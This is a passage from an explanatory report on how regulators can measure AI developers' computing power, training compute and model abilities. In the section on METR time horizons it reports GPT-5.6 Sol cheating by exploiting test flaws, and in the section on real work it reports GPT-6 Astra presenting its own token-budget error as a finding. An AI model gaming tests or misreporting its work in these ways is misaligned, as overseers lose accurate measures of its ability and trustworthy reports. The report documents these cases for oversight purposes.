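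Buyers evidently valued the H20 more than its peak arithmetic rate would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that it sold for an average of about $12,200 in 2024, against $28,200 for an H100 or H200, so customers paid 43% of the price for 15% of the peak rate. Scarcity probably explains part of this, because Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the better chips. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s that year. Those chips would add 150,000 H100e to an estimate of China's computing power based on peak arithmetic, or 1.2 million to one based on bandwidth.

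The US government eventually reached a similar view of the chip. In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on the H20, and Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth for connecting to other chips.

Bandwidth isn't a good universal unit either. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that trackers usually record the speed of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. This figure misses the main advantage of chips from Groq and Cerebras, which keep the model in memory on the processor itself. The post also objects to comparing operations across designs. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, for example, works with larger mathematical building blocks than a conventional chip, so one of its operations may accomplish more for each piece of data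 it fetches.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presented an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. The index rates a chip by how many requests it could serve at once under a fixed workload typical of AI agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, each request in that workload has 262,000 tokens of context already processed and stored, and the model handles about 1,000 new tokens on top.

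Because so much text is stored, memory size matters as well as memory speed. Suppose each request needs 10 gigabytes for its stored results, and the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, like those of the trillion-weight model in the first section. Eight H200s, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 gigabytes in total. After loading the weights, they have room for 62 requests, or about 8 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has around 20,700 gigabytes and can hold about 2,000 requests, or 28 per chip.

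A GB300 has only twice the memory of an H200, but in this example it holds 3.6 times as many requests. The extra capacity comes from the fast links within the rack, which let 72 chips share one copy of the weights. This example covers only memory capacity. The index also includes the speed of arithmetic, memory and links, and support for low-precision numbers. On the index, one GB300 equals 8 H200s, although its peak 8-bit rate is only about 2.5 times as high.

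The choice of unit can therefore reverse a comparison between two holders. A holder with 600,000 H200s has 600,000 H100e, and one with 200,000 GB300s has about 500,000. The first has more H100e, but the second has 2.7 times as much capacity for running agents, as measured by the index. The H200 also scores higher than the H100 on the index, although their peak rates are the same, because its larger memory and higher bandwidth both help with running agents.

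Differences of this size affect global estimates. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold on the index (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's peak computing power and 73% of its capacity on the index. Blackwell chips thus provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100e as the average of all other chips.

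Li expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the additions were growing more slowly than the stock. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was also an unusually large step. The next step, to Nvidia's VR200, is a factor of about 2.2 by the same model. An overseer who extended the 4.6-fold growth into later years would probably overestimate capacity.

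The index seems a much better guide than H100e to how many agents a fleet could run, but it estimates what hardware should achieve without accounting for how mature a chip's software is or how efficiently a particular AI model runs. When Epoch AI compared it with real results for one model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half of the predicted output. If every chip fell short by half, only the totals would need correcting, and comparisons between chips would still hold. But one model on one type of chip can't show that every chip falls short equally, and newer chips may fall further short because their software is often less mature.

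Measured results vary widely with the test. NVIDIA claims that a rack of GB300s supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s do, on a benchmark with an average of 27,000 tokens per request and a minimum speed for each agent. This is the company's own figure for a favourable case, and it compares performance per megawatt, whereas the index compares performance per chip. Even so, a strict speed requirement can widen the gap between generations well beyond the index's factor of 8.

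Software can matter more than any of this. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* compares systems with identical chips, or chips with equal peak rates, and reports that changing one part of the system raised output by from 1.9 times for memory bandwidth to 19 times for software. Wing VC is an investment firm, and such comparisons tend to feature large gains. But they suggest that a fleet's capacity could multiply without new chips, so a capacity figure needs a date and a description of the software.

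H100e remains a reasonable unit for training, which processes large batches of text in parallel and is therefore more often limited by arithmetic. The unit is also easy to calculate from public specifications. An overseer who wants to know about both training and inference should ask for the number of chips of each type, their memory and how they are linked, because an H100e total alone omits these details. The overseer can then calculate either measure and revise it when a better one appears.

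### Chips owned and chips used

A fleet expressed in the right unit still needs the right holder. What a developer can use is

used = owned − rented out or assigned elsewhere + rented in

and the two adjustments can be larger than the first term. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, the last term is almost the whole total. For Google DeepMind the middle term is large, because Google rents part of its fleet to other companies and assigns part to its own products.

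In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
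| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the totals from power capacity, spending and known data centres. It gives each uncertain input a range, draws thousands of random combinations and reports the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork. The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide up the chips. A regulator could remove most of that uncertainty by asking the parent companies how they do this.

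The order of the top two is unclear because their intervals overlap almost entirely. Epoch AI nevertheless says Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". The intervals alone don't support a claim that strong, since any value from 1.25 to 1.72 million fits both companies. The claim could still be right if the errors are linked, for example if both estimates depend on the same assumption about power per chip, but the table doesn't show whether they are.

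The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's total had passed 15 million, so these developers used around two-fifths of it. The rest includes computing power used by cloud customers, the parent companies' other products and smaller developers. A leading developer could rent more from this pool. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could use much more of the world's computing power over the next few years. It estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, growing more slowly than OpenAI's computing power.

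Figures for December 2025 were already old when Epoch AI published them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Spending doesn't convert directly into chips, because rental prices change and some of it pays for facilities still under construction, but Anthropic's position in the table may well have changed since December 2025.

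### From electrical power to chips

Analysts can estimate a fleet's computing power from its electrical power when the operator has not disclosed which chips it uses. OpenAI has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Electrical power roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew faster because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

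The conversion has three inputs besides the power itself:

H100e = power / (overhead × watts per chip) × H100e per chip

"Watts per chip" has to include the chip's share of the server around it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a standard server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Power usage effectiveness measures the data centre's overhead for cooling and power supply losses. It is the ratio of all the power entering the building to the power that reaches the computers, and 1.2 is a reasonable assumption for a modern AI data centre.

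With these assumptions, each H100 uses 1,530 watts of the building's power, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.24 million of them. A rack of 72 newer GB200s draws around 130 kilowatts, or 1,800 watts per chip, which overhead raises to about 2,170. The same 1.9 gigawatts would run about 880,000 of these chips, and since each counts as 2.5 H100e, the total would be 2.2 million H100e. A fleet that divided its power equally between the two types would come to about 1.7 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's median.

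That agreement shows the published figure is plausible, but the inputs here are round numbers and Epoch AI's model is more detailed. With an overhead of 1.4, the evenly divided fleet drops to 1.5 million. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts refers only to power that reaches the computers, the overhead no longer applies and the total rises to nearly 2.1 million. A company that reports its power should therefore state where it measured that power and whether the figure is a maximum or an average.

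The largest source of error is the mix of chips. Epoch AI's results imply about 1,940 watts per H100e for OpenAI in 2023, 1,550 in 2024 and 1,090 in 2025. An analyst who applied the 2023 ratio to OpenAI's 2025 power would get 980,000 H100e and miss more than two-fifths of the fleet. Sites also differ in the same period. Epoch AI gives about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts for Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic. That is 1,570 watts per H100e, well above OpenAI's average for 2025.

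The worldwide figures from January 2026, 15 million H100e and 10 gigawatts, imply only about 670 watts per H100e. Both figures are lower bounds, but the low ratio probably also means that the power estimate leaves out some of what a whole building draws. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts by 670 watts gives 2.8 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

The power method works best for setting an upper limit, since chips can't run on electricity that a site doesn't have. Outsiders can also use it to check a company's own chip count.

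### From nominal to usable power

Worldwide totals are based on sales figures, which count chips that manufacturers have sold or shipped. Some of those chips are still in transit or storage, and others are in buildings that have no power yet. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips but a shortage of powered buildings to plug them into. Epoch AI assumes that a chip probably lasts three to six years, so a running total of sales will also gradually include more chips that their owners have retired.

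Even when running, chips fall short of their peak rate. "Utilization" can mean the share of that peak a chip achieves, but operators often use it to mean the share of time the chip is busy. Because a chip waiting for memory counts as busy, a company could truthfully report 95% utilization while its chips achieve 30% of their peak.

Well-tuned systems typically reach 35% to 50% of their peak rate, and poorly tuned ones 10% to 20%. Inference is often lower because of the waiting described above, and the estimate for OpenAI in the first section used 5% to 30%. These percentages also depend on which peak rate is used. Meta reported 38% to 43% for training its largest Llama 3 model, relative to the H100's 16-bit rate. H100e uses the 8-bit rate, which is twice as high, so the same work comes to about 20% of that peak. Multiplying an H100e total by Meta's percentage would therefore overstate the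 usable power twofold.

Suppose a company has taken delivery of chips worth 1 million H100e. If 80% of them are installed and powered, and 95% of those are working on a given day, the equivalent of 760,000 H100s is working. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, these chips do the work of 304,000 H100s at peak, or about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A training run using all of this capacity would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in just under five hours. If the same chips were serving users at 10% of peak, they would do the work of 76,000 H100s at peak.

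Of these inputs, only the number of chips delivered is likely to appear in an ordinary inventory. Outsiders can use satellite images and electricity data to estimate what share of the chips have power, but they have little evidence about utilization unless the company provides it.

H100e totals need the utilization correction, but the Inference Performance Index already allows for much of the time that chips spend waiting for memory and for each other. An overseer who multiplied an index figure by a utilization of 10% would subtract the same losses twice. The right correction for the index is the ratio of measured to predicted output, which was about one half in the Kimi K3 test. Patel, Quilici, Shan and colleagues publish benchmark measurements, described in *InferenceX v2*, that could supply this ratio for other chips. The benchmark grew out of a project that continuously tested hundreds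 of chips with popular open-source software. Developers that run private software may get better or worse results, so a regulator would still need a company's own measurements to correct the figure for its fleet.

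## From a list of models to what the models can do

Two companies with the same usable computing power can get very different work out of it if one has a better model. A list of models usually gives names and release dates, from which an outsider can learn little about what the models can do. An oversight body can add a measure of ability based on either the compute used to train each model or tests of the model itself. Training compute is easy to calculate and available before the model exists, but it has become a less reliable guide to ability. Tests measure ability more directly, but results for the same model can vary widely depending on who runs the test and how.

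### Training compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They start from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's loss (how badly it predicts data). More compute lowers the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks, some of which are also dangerous, such as hacking. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures do more damage.

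Training compute also has practical advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing how the model works. Small developers mostly stay below any high threshold because they can't afford to cross it.

Heim and Koessler also consider the measure hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. Crossing a threshold should therefore lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. An inventory can use training compute to identify which models most urgently need an entry on their abilities, but not to fill in that entry.

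They name several measures that track risk better than training compute, including tests of ability and "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. They still prefer training compute as the first filter because the alternatives are harder to measure or become available too late.

### What weakens the link to ability

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed falls to a third each year. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years from now would then be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ today, so its effective compute would be 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A fixed compute threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Heim and Koessler expect this change to be gradual, so regulators could adjust the threshold over time. But they point out that the right direction isn't obvious.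 Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while evidence that models of a certain size are harmless would be a reason to raise it.

A harder problem is that developers now get much of a model's ability from stages after pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Scaling laws describe that stage, and later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, or 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a few percent more compute can have that effect, leaving it out makes the total easier to calculate but a worse guide to ability.

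Epoch AI made this objection in a post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. (Google DeepMind is subject to such thresholds, so it has an interest in the answer, although the post doesn't call for abolishing them.) When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

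That comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and because o1-high also uses more compute on each answer, so training does not explain the whole improvement. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its developer published scores from the same training run. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during that run, which used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

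Compute for reasoning training also grew fast, by about ten times every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace can't have lasted long, because a stage that uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training would catch up within five months and could then grow only about as fast as the developer's whole budget. Once it caught up, a rule that counted only pre-training compute would miss half the total.

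The training total doesn't include computing at run time. A model can do better if it runs for longer on a task, and software around it can give it a web browser, a database or a place to run code. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's Claude model a far more capable programming assistant without any further training. Two agencies could therefore list the same model and be able to do quite different things with it.

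### Counting the compute behind a distilled model

Distillation is the biggest problem for Heim and Koessler's claim that thresholds are hard to evade. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate the teacher's outputs. The student learns more from each operation than it would from raw text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the student's own training, which in DistilBERT's case would leave out at least 97% of the compute used to train the two models.

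*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules to close this gap. A developer would count all the compute it uses on a project, including compute for teacher models, creating training data, tests, and versions it discards. It could leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that it got free from others. It could also leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if it can justify this in a form that auditors can check.

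Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens, and then a student model with 25 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher processes all the student's training text so that the student can imitate its outputs. The table uses the earlier rules of thumb, which are six operations per weight per token for training a model and two for running it.

| Activity | Calculation | Operations |
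|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the student | 6 × 25 billion × 20 trillion | 0.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 11.5 × 10²⁵ |

Training the student takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Including the teacher's operations for the student raises the total to 1.9 × 10²⁵, which is above that threshold. The full project takes 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations, 38 times as many as training the student alone, and also exceeds the American state thresholds.

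If the teacher were a free open model from another company, the count under these rules would be 1.9 × 10²⁵, because the developer would still have to run it. If the developer had published the teacher shortly before starting on the student (Casper and colleagues suggest a window of about six months), regulators might want to count the teacher's training too. Otherwise, a company could release a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

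The rules also require an itemized report, regular updates, and a separate threshold for money. Without that threshold, a developer could stay under a compute limit by using text written by people, which is expensive but uses no compute, or under a spending limit by using text written by a model, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a figure that excluded the cost of training R1, the model it learned from.

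Researchers disagree about how much to count. Heim and Koessler suggest following the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and consider the exact details unimportant while training compute grows fourfold a year. Casper and colleagues think this guidance would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work, because it counts only the training that leads directly to the final model and excludes discarded branches. The worked example supports Casper and colleagues, because a factor of 38 is more than two years of growth at fourfold a year.

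But the full count isn't a good measure of ability either. If the company distilled five students from one teacher, each student's count would include the teacher's 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a small model for phones would appear almost as capable as the teacher. Synthetic data causes a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it with the larger GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, and nobody knows how much ability each of those operations added. An overseer should therefore ask for an itemized count, use the total to decide which models to test, and base the ability entry on the test results.

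### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test soon stops being informative, because the best models reach nearly full marks within a few years. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark (a standard test) is at the same time, from the pattern of scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

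expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%.

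The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. Epoch AI says absolute values are meaningless by themselves, so an entry of "ECI 166" is useful only next to other entries. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* pairs the numbers with benchmark scores to make them more concrete. GPT-5 nano, at about 139, solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a private set of research-level mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini, at about 142, solved 19%.

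According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both stood at 166 in October 2026, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A legislator shouldn't read much into gaps that small. By the formula, moving from 166 to 167 raises the expected score on WeirdML by about one percentage point and on ARC-AGI by about 0.2, so older benchmarks can hardly separate these models. In November, Epoch AI changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better, with a 90% interval for each model. An entry should include that interval and the date, because a model's value can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

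The index uses no information about training compute, so it is a useful check on the compute entry. If a model has a high index but surprisingly little reported compute, an overseer can ask whether the model was distilled or whether the developer counted compute too narrowly.

One number can't describe a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this by comparing models with people. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the post proposes measuring four skills separately.

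The model with the best overall score can still do badly in a particular field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. An agency that picked it for programming because of its overall score would have chosen poorly.

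Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index is probably more useful to a security committee than the general one. In October, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) scored about the same on the cybersecurity index as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Indexes work well for judging which models are ahead, by roughly how long, and whether progress is speeding up. But developers can train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, so their real lag may be longer.

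### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports capability as a length of time, which is easier to picture. It measures how long its tasks take skilled people, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

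A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On the set of tasks METR was using in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the rest of METR's curve, because each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, which is about a third for Opus 4.5. The model's expected success rate on eight-hour tasks would then be about 43%, and its horizon at 90% success would be about 7 minutes.

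So "Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks" and "Opus 4.5 can be trusted with seven-minute tasks" could describe the same test results. The success rate to require depends on the consequences of a failure. If a programmer can run an agent twice and see at once whether its code works, the 50% horizon is reasonable. An agency that sends letters to benefit claimants without checking them would need a success rate far above 80%.

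At least for Opus 4.5, the set of tasks affects the time horizon less than the chosen success rate does. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes on a newer set of tasks, about a tenth longer than the earlier estimate.

A much bigger discrepancy appeared in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated, meaning that it exploited a flaw in the test to pass without doing the task as intended. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating was scored as failure and over 270 hours, or 24 times as long, when cheating was scored as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. The lower figure is the better guide to useful work, although it may be too low, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. An entry should give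 the scoring rule and the cheating rate, because a supervisor of autonomous agents would also want to know how often the model cheats.

Even a robust horizon applies only to METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained and which a computer can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, models completed real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's published number to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He estimates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

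Part of that gap comes from the definition of task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the work can be up to ten times faster, so a two-hour METR task might take a company's own engineer 12 minutes. Another part comes from inferring a time horizon from an ECI score. When Epoch AI introduced the ECI, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a model at 166 should have about nine times the horizon of GPT-5, but nobody can confirm this with tasks that become unreliable at 16 hours. Using an ECI score to fill in a missing time horizon would therefore be unwise.

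Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The companies decide what counts as a success, and their staff choose which tasks to give the models. The comparison still shows that an overseer who wants to know what a developer's agents accomplish should ask for success rates on the developer's own work, which OpenAI and Google have started to publish. It does not show that METR's measurements are wrong.

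### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried something similar on a small scale. It gave models 11 tasks that its employees do, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it would apply to a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best of six models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. If a person had submitted any of the models' work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

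The failures were substantial. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented this as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's clean ones. The models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis.

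*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reported on six newer models. None of them met the employee standard either, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores. A model can therefore lead this general index and still need a person to check its work on ordinary office tasks.

These tests cover one research organization and very few tasks, so a tax authority or a hospital might get quite different results. But an agency could copy the method with a dozen of its own tasks, the marking standard it already uses for staff, and some time from the people who do the work. The results would show whether the agency can use the output without fixing it first. They will change one task at a time as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first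 try, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that step.

### Developers' own danger thresholds

Some developers also rate their models against levels of danger that they define themselves. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. The company decides whether a model has reached each level and applies stricter safeguards if it has.

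Such a rating can give an overseer a direct warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, based on tests without the safeguards that protect the released product. An oversight body can conclude that the developer itself considers the unprotected model dangerous, and that it matters a great deal who can access it. But the body can't tell how far the model exceeds the threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, so that test could not measure any greater ability.

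A threshold that a model has not crossed is harder to interpret. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of specialists used it on difficult biological and chemical problems for 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. In the two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often rated its ideas as more original than they were.

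Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he complains that the company hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. This is a serious weakness in an ability entry, because "below CB-2" would have been equally true at 8.4 days and at 15. A legislator who saw only the rating would not have known that the figure had nearly doubled. The entry should therefore include the underlying results as well as the rating.

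Two companies' ratings are as hard to compare as the test results in their state transparency reports, but outside testers help. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the new Claude models before release. Their involvement is worth recording next to the rating if the entry states which version they tested.

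### What a model entry has to state

The exact version matters because a product name can cover several models. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's headline estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research referred to a separate internal model. A reader who attributed all these results to "Mythos 5.2" would be combining two models and at least three versions. An entry should therefore give an identifier for the precise set of weights, and every test result should include the identifier of the weights tested.

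A complete list must include models that only the developer's staff can use. These may be its most capable models, and a list compiled from product announcements would leave them out. Each entry should include whether the model is internal only and, if so, since when.

Safeguards can turn one model into two products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse, and organizations have to apply for Mythos. An agency that lists both in its inventory has one set of abilities with two sets of permissions. Each test result should include whether the safeguards were on, because a test with them on shows what an ordinary user can get, while a test with them off shows what the model could do for its developer or a thief.

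Tools and surrounding software can change the ranking of two models. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a software environment called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Each model also attempted each task three times, and even the best model succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

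The software can matter even more than that. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) confirms that score for a setup with memory features that OpenAI designed, but reports 62.7% for the standard setup that the foundation uses to compare models. Both scores are valid, but an overseer comparing developers should use the standard one, while an overseer asking what OpenAI itself could do should use the higher one.

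The run-time budget is the amount of time, tokens or money the model may use on a task. OpenAI's OSWorld 2.0 results are a good example of how to report it. On this test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Including the times lets readers see that the higher-scoring model was also nearly twice as fast.

Models from different companies are often harder to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh". Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine in which another model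 had stepped in. The difference in cost is too large for these details to explain, but the 5.5-point lead could change if both models were scored on the same 122 tasks.

An entry with all of this still fits on half a page. The example below describes an invented internal model, the student from the worked count.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Student-1, weights dated 3 November 2026 |
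| Availability | Internal only since 10 November 2026 |
| Training compute | 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations, of which 1.12 × 10²⁶ for training and running the teacher |
| General ability | ECI 160 (90% interval 157 to 163), calculated on 1 December 2026 |
| Time horizon | 6 hours at 50% success and 50 minutes at 80%, with cheating scored as failure |
| Own work | Output usable without correction on 3 of 12 staff tasks |
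| Danger rating | Below the developer's top cyber level, with test scores attached; an outside tester checked the same version |
| Tools in tests | Code editor, command line and web search |
| Run-time budget in tests | Up to 2 hours and 3 million tokens per task, one attempt |
| Safeguards | Off in tests; off for 40 security staff and on for everyone else |

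## From computing power to numbers of agents or workers

An overseer who knows how much computing power a developer can use, and what its models can do, still has to work out how many copies of those models could run. Analysts count either digital workers, measured in human working days on tasks the AI can do, or concurrent agents, which are model sessions running at the same time, regardless of what they get done. The result depends heavily on the method. One calculation equates the chips OpenAI used for inference in autumn 2025 to about 100,000 workers, and another to 80 million.

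### The formula for digital workers

The number of digital workers is

digital workers = *F* / (*c* × *t*)

*F* is the number of operations the chips actually perform for inference in a day. *c* is the number of operations the model needs for each token, which is about twice the number of its active weights. *t* is the number of tokens the model needs to do what a person does in an eight-hour working day. Dividing *F* by *c* gives the number of tokens per day, and dividing that number by *t* gives the number of human working days the chips could supply each day.

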